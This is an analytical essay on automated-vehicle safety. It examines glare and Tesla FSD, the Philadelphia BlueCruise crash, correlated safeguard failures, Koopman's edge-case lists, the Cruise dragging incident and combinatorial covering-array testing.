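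Driver assistance may make glare more dangerous in one respect. People who drive unaided and cannot see have an obvious reason to slow down, but a driver using FSD may assume that the car can still see. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asked Tesla whether its publicity overstates what the system can do, citing among its examples a post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

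The opposite effect is also possible, because cameras may sometimes detect a car or a person that a dazzled driver has missed. If FSD then brakes in time, the avoided crash doesn't appear in crash counts. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to compare Teslas driving into a low sun with and without FSD, on similar roads and at similar times of day.

The new UN rules require an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a competent human, who slows down when unable to see the road. A system that crashed less often than people who keep their speed in glare could therefore still fall short of that standard.

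### Whether radar would remove the common cause

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021, against the advice of some of its engineers, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Radar works by sending out radio waves and measuring their echoes, so sun glare does not affect it. Radio waves also pass through fog and dust much better than light does. Radar is good at detecting vehicles, and might have detected the stopped 4Runner or some of the vehicles that FSD lost track of or never detected in other crashes.

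People on foot are harder for radar to detect than cars because they reflect radio waves more weakly. A simple radar may also fail to separate a person from a stopped car beside them. Some systems ignore all echoes from stationary objects because road signs and bridges produce so many.

Musk argues that radar adds more noise than information. He told Electrek's editor that cameras alone would be safer than cameras combined with ordinary radar, though he conceded that high-resolution radar would be an improvement. He said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice, and Electrek responds that it is now widely available. His argument is strongest in clear conditions, where cameras work well and a false radar echo may make the car brake unnecessarily. It is much weaker in glare, because the cameras then provide less information that radar noise could degrade.

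Tesla may have studied this question itself. During the first phase of the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and the agency has asked for everything related to it. Electrek takes the title as a sign that Tesla knew its cameras were not enough, but a title is weak evidence, and the document is not public.

In the earlier example, suppose that radar detects four out of five of the people whom the cameras miss, in glare and elsewhere. Total misses then fall from 209 to about 42, a large improvement. But 40 of those 42 still happen in glare, because glare still causes crashes, people still get out of their cars, and the cameras still miss one in five of them. Radar would therefore reduce the effect of the common cause without removing it. Ice or wet snow over the sensor can also impair radar, so it might have helped less on the morning of the Fort Worth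 pile-up.

A vehicle can also slow down whenever it cannot see far enough ahead, whatever sensors it has. This would protect people on the road even if the cameras detected them late. However, the drivers behind it are looking into the same sun and may not brake in time.

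## The Ford crash in Philadelphia: safeguards that fail under the same conditions

On the night of 3 March 2024, a Ford on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stopped car at 72 mph (116 km/h), and two men died. A low sun dazzled both the driver and the cameras at Rimrock, but weather played no part in Philadelphia, where the night was clear and the road was dry. Five safeguards could have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but none of them slowed the Ford.

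The Ford, an electric Mustang Mach-E SUV, was in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Its driver could let go of the wheel but still had to watch the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers this crash and a similar one eight days earlier in San Antonio, Texas, where another Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver.

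### Where the victims were

The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. in a work zone, where the speed limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The left shoulder was about 1.4 metres wide, too narrow for either car to pull off the road. The Ford drove into the back of the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius.

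The Prius driver was standing on the road near the left side of the Elantra. The impact threw him over the median barrier into the southbound lanes, where at least one other vehicle struck him. The Elantra driver was still getting out of his car, according to the NTSB, and damage to his door suggests that it was open. Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026) says that both men were on the roadway and that the two cars had collided earlier. The police report describes a breakdown, but a woman who had swerved around the cars told police that she had seen a crash ahead, which may explain the account of an earlier collision.

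### What each safeguard did

The first safeguard was the driver. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A blood test also found the active substance in cannabis, but did not show when she had used it. A cabin camera image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone.

The shape of the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 160 m away, which is about 5 seconds at 71 mph and nearly 8 seconds at 45 mph. With the dry-road figures used earlier, a car needs about 108 m to stop from 72 mph and 50 m from 45 mph, so an attentive driver with the full view could have stopped even at 72 mph. However, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the stopped cars and may have hidden them until it did. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

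Driver monitoring was the second safeguard. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the system alerts the driver after 5 seconds of looking away from the road. It alerted the driver 26 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds it classified her as attentive, with high confidence, because her gaze was directed at the windshield. Investigators later had a man hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a parked Mach-E. When he looked at the phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield. Ford did not design the system to detect drunkenness.

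The car requested a forward collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds before the crash. The NTSB could not tell whether the warning sounded, but it would have come too late.

Automatic emergency braking never engaged. The system combines camera and radar data and brakes only at the highest of six confidence levels. Two seconds before impact, the sensors were tracking a moving car, probably the Genesis. They first detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, when it was 15 m away, and only at the lowest confidence level. A lower threshold would hardly have helped by then, because even immediate full braking over those 15 m would have reduced the impact speed only to about 64 mph. The system's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph, so at 72 mph it could not protect the man beside the Elantra.

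The last safeguard, speed limitation, was apparently off. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control reads speed limits from signs and maps, and drivers can set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. BlueCruise works without this feature. In a 45 mph zone, the feature would have capped the speed at 65 mph, so the NTSB inferred that the driver was not using it. The car does not record whether the feature is on, and the inference assumes that the camera had read the temporary signs. The car's map still gave a limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph.

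### Why a stopped car at night is hard to detect at speed

The NTSB concluded that the Ford's warning and braking systems likely could not handle the combination of a stationary car, highway speed and darkness. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach the confidence level needed to brake under these conditions.

Each condition makes the others harder to deal with. Signs and bridges also return radar echoes, so the system needs the camera to confirm that a stationary object is a car. The camera captures less detail in the dark, and at high speed it must identify the car from further away. To stop on a dry road, a car must begin full braking 75 m before the obstacle if it is travelling at 72 mph, and about 30 m before it at 45 mph.

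The San Antonio crash supports this explanation. Police found no signs that the Ford driver was intoxicated, the road was lit and straight, and no other car had suddenly revealed the Honda, but the Ford never requested emergency braking. Its driver had been glancing at the navigation screen and looked at the road for only 1 of the last 5 seconds. The monitoring system still classed him as attentive, because a glance of just 0.2 seconds at the road restarted its timer.

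The Mach-E had done well in published tests, but these were much easier and did not show that its emergency braking would work at 72 mph in the dark. When Ford built the two cars, the US government's rating programme tested emergency braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and the European programme at no more than 50 mph.

Ford designed its cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, because a car that mistakes a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard on a highway may be hit from behind. Emergency braking also has a good record overall. NTSB chair Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, cited a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found 50 per cent fewer rear-end crashes among vehicles with both collision warning and emergency braking. But that figure is an average over all conditions, so it could hold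 even if the systems prevented no crashes into stopped cars at high speed in the dark.

Each safeguard's limits are acceptable only if another safeguard works in the same conditions. Cruise control need not respond to stationary cars at 72 mph if emergency braking will stop for them. Emergency braking need not activate in doubtful cases if the driver is watching the road. But a driver in hands-free mode may be relying on the car both to watch the road and to brake.

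### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that a car has three safeguards, and that each fails in 1 of 100 encounters with a stopped vehicle. If their failures were independent, all three would fail together in

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of encounters. Now suppose that one condition, present in 1 of 1,000 encounters, defeats all three. They then fail together at least once in 1,000 encounters, which is a thousand times as often.

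An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would miss this problem. In 1,000 encounters, each safeguard fails 10 times, and the shared condition causes only one of those failures. The engineer would find that each safeguard failed 1 time in 100, the same rate as if they were independent. To see the difference, the engineer would need to know which safeguards failed in the same encounter.

A shared weakness also affects which improvements are worth making. In the table, any fourth safeguard also fails 1 time in 100.

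| Safeguards | How often all fail together |
|---|---|
| Three, independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three with a shared weakness | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same three, after engineers eliminate all their other failures | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same three and a fourth with the same weakness | about 1 in 1,000 |
| The same three and an independent fourth | about 1 in 100,000 |

The shared condition can make a joint failure much more likely even if it doesn't defeat the safeguards every time. Suppose each of the three safeguards fails in half of the encounters where the condition is present, independently of the others. All three then fail in an eighth of those encounters, or about 1 in 8,000 encounters overall. This is still more than a hundred times the estimate for independent safeguards, which is why aviation rules call for evidence of independence.

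These figures are invented, and 1 in 1,000 is probably much too low for darkness at highway speed. Most of the roadside assistance worker deaths counted by the AAA Foundation happened in the dark. Dangerous conditions are overrepresented among deaths, but it is clearly not rare for a stopped car to be on a fast road at night.

The Ford's collision warning, emergency braking and cruise control relied on the same radar and camera, so they were not three independent safeguards. The driver is a more independent safeguard. The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars in Philadelphia, although she then lost control and hit the barriers, and another driver changed lanes in time in San Antonio. Human drivers therefore do not fail in darkness at highway speed as reliably as the Ford's sensors did.

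But the driver is not fully independent of the automation either. The NTSB cites several studies in which drivers were more likely to use phones or screens, or looked away from the road for longer, when a driver assistance system was steering. If a manufacturer used data from unassisted driving to estimate how often drivers fail to notice a stopped car, the estimate would probably be too low for drivers using the system.

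### What the NTSB considered the cause

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, which cannabis may have worsened, and distracted, likely by her phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, contributed to the crash, as did Ford's poor integration of speed limitation with BlueCruise, which let her drive that fast. The NTSB did not treat the crash mainly as a failure of sensors, and it listed the limits of emergency braking as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash but not in this one.

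This ordering seems right, because a sober driver watching the road at 45 mph would probably have had time to react. Prosecutors charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to the Associated Press.

Even so, the driver's impairment and the sensors' weakness were somewhat related. Drunk driving is more common at night, when cameras also have more difficulty detecting a stopped car. Alcohol can also help create the hazard. The Honda driver in San Antonio probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 g/dL, and the NTSB thought this might be why he had stopped in the middle lane.

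An automated driving system cannot be drunk or look at a phone, but its manufacturer would have to show that its sensors alone can detect a stopped car in the dark when the automated vehicle is travelling at highway speed.

### Recommendations and the new braking standard

The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to limit speeding more tightly, based on the system's capabilities and on traffic and road conditions. Lower speed would help several safeguards at once. In Philadelphia, it would have given the driver more time, and the NTSB found that at 45 mph the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert her sooner or reduce the harm. The agency also asked Ford to improve driver monitoring so that it detects repeated short distractions and distinguishes looking at the road from looking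 at a phone.

The NTSB also asked the U.S. Department of Transportation for guidelines on driver assistance, including maximum speeds that suit what the systems can do. It asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, records of how assistance systems behave before a crash, and automatic crash reports to manufacturers. It repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers.

Better records would help engineers measure how often safeguards fail together. Ford learned of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted it, and the main BlueCruise recorder had saved only 2 seconds of data from before the impact. It saved no data from the San Antonio crash. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported to NHTSA 35 crashes involving driver assistance, while Tesla reported 2,439. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars sent automatically, so the difference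 is weak evidence of which system is safer.

Ford does not seem to have replied publicly to the recommendations. In the Associated Press report, the company says only that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention.

A new federal standard, FMVSS 127, will require automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles, most of them by September 2029. Cars must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and the NTSB says this also applies at night with low-beam headlights. They must avoid pedestrians at up to about 45 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must come on before a collision with a vehicle, but the standard sets no minimum reduction in speed.

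That omission matters for a crash like the one in Philadelphia. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking where a car at 62 mph must brake to stop in time. Braking at that point would cut the estimated risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 per cent to less than 1 per cent. But a car that began braking only 15 m before the Elantra would apparently also meet the standard, and it would still have hit the Elantra at about 64 mph.

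NHTSA clarified parts of the standard in November 2024 but denied other requests for changes, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an association of carmakers, asked a federal court to review the standard. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give manufacturers two more years, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). The case was on hold at that time, and the 2029 deadline remained in force.

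## A list of driving conditions and the number of its combinations

The crashes at Fort Worth, Rimrock and Philadelphia each involved a different combination of fairly ordinary conditions. To anticipate the next such crash, an engineer could list every condition that matters and work through the possible combinations. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) began such a list in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, basing it on their experience with various autonomous vehicle projects and arranging it along four axes.

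| Axis | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions (the ODD) | icing, glare, visibility, slope, friction, out-of-date maps |
| Objects and events | civilians directing traffic, spilled cargo, parades, vehicles that unexpectedly fail to move |
| Manoeuvres | turns, lane changes, leaving a highway, keeping rescuers safe after a crash |
| Fault management | mud or ice on a sensor, a blown tyre, wrong map data, gaps in training data |

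The list also includes driver assistance systems that hit stationary vehicles, so it contained the main factors in all three crashes before any of them happened. But a list of single conditions does not show that glare can bring people onto the road as well as hide them.

A combination includes entries from all four axes. On the winter highway, it might consist of ice and darkness, people standing between stopped cars, a lane change, and a film of ice over the radar. Braking instead of changing lanes would make it a different combination, in which the main danger may come from behind.

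Koopman and Fratrik require developers to address every combination. For each one, a developer can show that the vehicle handles it, exclude it from the conditions in which the vehicle operates, or argue that it is too improbable to matter. The last option requires a rigorous justification, because a large fleet often encounters improbable combinations.

Excluding a combination of conditions also takes work. An operator can keep its vehicles in the garage when ice is forecast, but it cannot stop people from walking onto the road, so the vehicle must still recognise when it is outside its limits.

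### How quickly the combinations multiply

Suppose that a developer reduces the list to 20 factors and gives each of them four values. Visibility, for example, might be clear, hazy, foggy or very foggy. The number of combinations is

4^20 = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that needed one second for each would take about 35,000 years. Every further factor with four values multiplies the total by four, and 20 factors is a modest number, since weather and similar conditions alone account for about a dozen entries on the list.

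Many of these combinations are impossible or harmless. Freezing rain does not fall on a hot afternoon, and the blue stop signs found in some places make no difference on a motorway without stop signs. However, ruling out impossible pairs still leaves a very large number of combinations. A rule that one value of one factor cannot occur with one value of another removes a sixteenth of the total. Ten such rules, with each of the 20 factors appearing in only one rule, leave (15/16)^10 of the total, which is 52 per cent, or 577 billion combinations.

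Narrowing the operational design domain is much more effective, because it removes whole values:

| Values left for each of 20 factors | Combinations | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
| 3 | 3.5 billion | 110 years |
| 2 | 1.0 million | 12 days |

Koopman and Fratrik also see an advantage in limited domains. A shuttle that runs only by day, in dry weather and on one route can ignore much of the list. But an operator has little control over some factors, such as how people behave, and a robotaxi that runs only in perfect conditions will have few customers.

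Nobody can list all the dangerous combinations that remain. An engineer needs a reason to rule out a combination as harmless, and looking for reasons one combination at a time takes as long as testing. The list of factors is also almost certainly incomplete, according to its authors. Dividing a continuous quantity into four values can hide the point at which a vehicle fails. In the earlier stopping-distance example, a car on a dry road had only 4 m to spare in fog, so slightly thicker fog would have caused a collision even though the visibility entry was still "foggy".

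The order of events matters too. A list of present conditions may describe an empty lane in the same way as a lane where a person was visible two seconds ago but no longer is. Koopman and Fratrik did not resolve how to manage all these combinations without missing conditions that are dangerous only together, and they called solving this an essential next step.

### What the standard UL 4600 asks for

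UL 4600, the safety standard that recommends summing a vehicle's risks, is less strict than Koopman and Fratrik. Its 2020 edition, as UL describes it, requires a safety case and a log of hazards but accepts any reasonable way of finding the hazards. The standard also contains lists of prompts, or items for a design team to consider. UL calls these lists non-exhaustive in the 2023 edition and expects teams to add whatever is relevant to their own vehicle and its operational design domain.

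A team therefore cannot excuse a missing combination by saying the prompts did not include it. But the standard's scope does not set how many combinations to examine or how to choose them. Assessors judge whether the safety case is "reasonably complete", and two assessors could easily disagree about whether a case that treats ice and pedestrians in separate chapters meets this requirement.

### Why fixing known failures may remove little risk

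Developers who rely on road testing instead of a list of combinations, fixing each problem as it appears, can miss dangerous combinations. Koopman (2018) gives an example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. Suppose a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers test it for a billion miles. They will see about 1,000 surprises, but how much they can learn from them depends on how many kinds there are.

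If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a developer whose cars drive a billion miles sees each kind about ten times and can fix nearly all of them. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the developer sees only 1 per cent of them over the same distance. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles.

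The probability that a given kind never appears during testing is e^(−m/M), where m is the distance tested and M the average distance between its appearances. The same formula gives the cases in between:

| Kinds of surprise | Each occurs once in | Risk left after a billion miles and all fixes | Miles between surprises afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | 0.005% | 22 billion |
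| 1,000 | 1 billion miles | 37% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 billion miles | 90% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 99% | 1.01 million |

These figures assume that every fix works and causes no new fault, so real testing would achieve less. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, add that simulation does not solve the problem. A developer can simulate a rare event as often as they like, but someone must first know that the event is worth simulating.

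Nobody has shown that real roads resemble the bottom row. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" in his slides, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) claims only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. A developer can use its own records to estimate the share of risk that comes from kinds of surprise not yet seen. The estimate is the share of all recorded surprises whose kind has appeared only once. In the second row, about 370 of the 1,000 surprises would be of this sort, which matches the 37 per cent. The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a person on ice at noon and a person on ice at dusk are one kind or two.

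The number of combinations is one reason to expect a heavy tail. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that a world with many dimensions has exponentially many corners, and that patching one doesn't fix the others. This is too pessimistic if a single fix covers many combinations. Fog on ice occurs in 4^18, or 69 billion, of the 1.1 trillion combinations, and slowing down enough makes a vehicle safer in most of them. The tail is heavy only if a large part of the risk comes from combinations that share no simple remedy.

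Koopman, Kane and Black also object to the assumption that vehicles in a fleet encounter exceptional events independently. A blizzard affects every vehicle in a city, and Halloween brings out strangely dressed pedestrians everywhere on the same evening. Developers who repair faults as they appear count on time between the first failure and the next. They don't have that time if a surprise occurs once a year on average but all its occurrences over twenty years fall on one night.

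### Rare combinations of ordinary things

Engineers often call a combination of ordinary conditions a corner case. Koopman, Kane and Black give the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian on the carriageway. They call such a combination an edge case only if it is infrequent and produces a new effect that the system cannot handle without special design work. By this definition, whether a combination is an edge case depends on the vehicle as well as the conditions.

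In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026) applies the same idea to systems that learn from data. He describes a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any reasonable set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but may contain few examples of a worker holding the sign.

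The arrangement of the person, the pole and the sign changes what the vehicle should do, so they have no shared margin to reduce. Fog on ice is a different type of interaction, because both hazards reduce the same stopping margin.

### The Cruise crash: when pulling over does harm

A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a sensible action can become harmful when combined with other conditions. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in the city. At 9:29 p.m. a pedestrian crossed in front of one against the signal, then stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The empty robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped.

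About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over with the woman still underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph, then stopped because her body made a wheel slip. She survived with severe injuries. Koopman (2024) pieced together this timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned and filed with a Californian regulator (Cruise, 2024). The investigation included a technical report by the engineering firm Exponent.

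Pulling over after a collision is often right, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may be hit again or block an ambulance. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about robotaxis blocking their way. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, thinks this criticism may have influenced the robotaxi's design, though the investigation report does not include this explanation.

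According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software selected whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car should have stayed put. But the woman was lying so close to the car that its lidars detected little more than her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the collision as a side impact, after which the car was designed to pull over.

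The car was also already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but it moved because its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The dragging required a condition from each of the four axes: a wrong map, a person thrown by another vehicle, a pull-over manoeuvre and a failure to track her position. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the usual sense. The pull-over manoeuvre would probably have passed tests that used ordinary side impacts.

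The robotaxi had also assessed the road users around it separately. Before the first collision, it had correctly detected the Nissan and the pedestrian and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision. It checked whether either path would conflict with its own, but not whether the Nissan might hit the pedestrian.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. She landed about 6.5 m in front of it when it was travelling at 18.4 mph. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the braking distance from that speed is 4.9 m, which leaves about 0.2 seconds to begin full braking. That is too short for a person, but perhaps just long enough for a faster computer. The car took more than half a second to send a braking command. Koopman concludes from Exponent's calculations that an immediate response would have avoided contact, while Exponent wrote in its own summary that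 the collision may have been unavoidable and that human drivers would probably have hit her too.

The robotaxi had more time earlier, when it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. It accelerated because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The case against the second movement is much stronger, and Exponent agrees that an attentive human would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

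### How rare the Cruise crash was

During Cruise's first analysis, staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagrees, because cars do hit pedestrians and throw them into other lanes. Cruise later reviewed its driving data and ran simulations for about three weeks, then estimated that this fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 such collisions.

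The staff were describing the exact scene, with a Nissan, a raised leg and a mislabelled lane edge, which may never happen again. The estimate covers every collision in which the same fault could cause serious injury, and a safety case needs the probability of that whole group. An engineer can make almost any past crash look impossible by multiplying the probabilities of all its details.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed the part that detects collisions. It said that with the new version, the robotaxi would have stayed still on 2 October. Koopman proposes a broader remedy in which, after any crash with a pedestrian, a car waits for remote staff to confirm that it may move. The robotaxi had requested remote help but started moving before it received an answer. Waiting would also protect people in positions that the designers had not imagined, provided that the car detected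 that it might have hit somebody. But a car stopped on a fast road could cause another crash.

### Whether learned systems can do without a list

Cruise's software combined a learned model, which predicted how other road users would move, with programmed responses to a collision. Many developers are now moving to end-to-end systems, which use learning for the whole process from sensor data to driving. Supporters of these systems argue that they can handle combinations of conditions that were not in their training data, so nobody needs to list them.

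Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in February 2026 that collecting edge cases, which he compared to a game of Pokémon, does not work because new situations keep turning up. A 16-year-old who has just passed a driving course has seen very little, but can reason about unfamiliar situations. Olson expects that a system that reasons about how people behave will need much less data than one that memorises. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, likewise considers more flexible reasoning a major benefit of end-to-end systems.

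Olson and Koopman agree that nobody can collect all the edge cases, but they disagree about whether learning makes the missing ones harmless. One argument for Olson's view is that a system may not need an example of every combination if it has learned what each condition does. A system that has learned to keep its stopping distance within its range of vision, and to allow for poor grip, should slow down in fog on ice even if it has never seen the two together. Olson also says that general vision algorithms already do "a pretty good job" with odd sights like a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. But he sells automated driving, and neither he nor Carlson gave Tech Brew failure rates for combinations missing from the training data.

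The evidence on the other side is also thin. In 2018 Koopman showed examples of learned detectors that missed a person standing next to a light pole or in front of a dark vehicle, both very ordinary combinations. Those detectors are long out of date. More recently he cited a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behavior hard to correct, but calls this speculation.

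The report counts against the idea that reasoning will make up for gaps in the data, because most new drivers learn the school bus rule quickly. The rule also depends on context, since a bus's stop sign applies only when it is extended. The report is not direct evidence about rare combinations, because school buses are common. Koopman adds that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations and so may not request remote help when they need it.

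Developers could test generalisation directly by training a system on examples of people and examples of icy roads, but none of people on icy roads, and then seeing how it drives when it meets both. If it drives as well as a system trained on all the examples, it has generalised across that pair. This would not show that it can deal with a worker holding a stop sign, where the combination changes the meaning of what the vehicle sees.

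A manufacturer that relies on generalisation would still need a list, but for testing rather than training. Its safety case must include evidence that the vehicle copes with combinations it was not trained on, and somebody must choose which ones to test. If developers then train the system on the combinations it failed, they will need new ones for the next test, because passing the old ones would no longer be evidence of generalisation.

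## Testing pairs and triples of conditions

Developers choosing which combinations of conditions to test can start with small ones. Combinatorial testing covers every pair of conditions, or every triple, in a small number of tests. Engineers were testing software by pairs in the early 1990s, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later helped extend the method to larger combinations. The method works well if most failures require only two or three conditions. This seems to be true of ordinary software but is less certain for automated vehicles.

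### A covering array built by hand

Suppose there are three factors with two values each. The road is dry or icy, it is light or dark, and a person is or is not on the road. Testing every combination takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 tests, but four tests are enough for every pair:

| Test | Road | Light | Person on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | light | no |
| 2 | dry | dark | yes |
| 3 | icy | light | yes |
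| 4 | icy | dark | no |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of their values. Three tests would not be enough, because road and light alone have four pairs and each test covers only one.

A table like this is a covering array. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) classifies such arrays by strength. In an array of strength t, every combination of values of any t factors appears in at least one test. This table has strength 2.

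None of the four tests puts a person on an icy road in the dark, so a vehicle that fails only when all three hazards coincide would pass. If testers swap "yes" and "no" in the last column, the table still contains every pair, and test 4 now combines all three hazards. Testers can therefore begin with the combinations that worry them and let a program fill in the remaining pairs. But if the vehicle fails test 4, they don't know whether the failure needs all three hazards. Ice and a person might have been enough, and no other test combines those two.

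### From three factors to twenty

The saving grows with the number of factors. Twenty factors with four values each have 1.1 trillion full combinations. There are 190 ways to choose two of these factors, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for a total of 3,040 pairs. There are 1,140 ways to choose three factors, each with 64 triples of values, for a total of 72,960 triples.

Each test gives a value to all 20 factors, so it contains 190 pairs and 1,140 triples at once. Covering all pairs therefore takes at least 3,040/190 = 16 tests, and covering all triples takes at least 72,960/1,140 = 64. The same calculation works for larger groups:

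| Strength | Combinations of values to cover | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,040 | 16 |
| 3 | 72,960 | 64 |
| 4 | 1,240,320 | 256 |
| 5 | 15,876,096 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 158,760,960 | 4,096 |

Real arrays are larger than the minimum because tests inevitably repeat some combinations. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that testers may need two or three times the minimum in practice. An array of 151 tests can cover all triples of 10 four-valued factors, while covering them with randomly chosen tests takes more than 900.

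The number of tests is proportional to v^t log n, where v is the number of values per factor, t is the strength (2 for pairs, 3 for triples) and n is the number of factors. Going from 10 factors to 20 multiplies log n by only 1.3, so covering all triples of 20 factors should take roughly 200 tests.

Random tests show why the number grows so slowly with n. A random test has a 1/64 chance of containing a particular triple of values, so every 44 or so additional tests halve the expected number of missing triples. With 10 factors there are 7,680 triples, and about 570 random tests bring the expected number of missing ones below one. The figure of over 900 is higher because it is the number needed to be almost certain that none is missing. With 20 factors there are 9.5 times as many triples, but only about 140 more tests are needed.

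Covering quadruples of conditions takes about four times as many tests as covering triples, because a random test contains a particular quadruple with a probability of 1/256, compared with 1/64 for a triple. Using eight values per factor instead of four also raises the minimum number of tests for triples from 64 to 512. NIST therefore advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about 10, but it has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors.

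Some pairs of conditions are impossible. *ComOpT* (2021), which describes a tool for testing automated driving, gives the example of a left turn on a straight road. Nobody can run a test that contains such a pair, so the tester also loses the 189 other pairs in it. The program that builds the array must therefore be given a list of pairs to avoid.

### The evidence that few factors cause most failures

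In 1999, NIST began studying how many conditions it takes to cause a software failure. Wallace and Kuhn, in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, examined 15 years of American recalls in which nobody had died or been injured. The most complicated failure required four conditions, which Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) list as a dose given on demand, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a particular battery status.

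Researchers then examined other kinds of software. The table shows what share of failures needed no more than a given number of factors.

| Software | 1 factor | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
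| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei derived the interaction rule from these figures. It holds that one or two factors cause most failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more. But the systems differ a lot. Tests of all pairs would have missed 3 per cent of the medical failures, 38 per cent of those in network security and 47 per cent of those in the aircraft software, though researchers had planted the aircraft faults.

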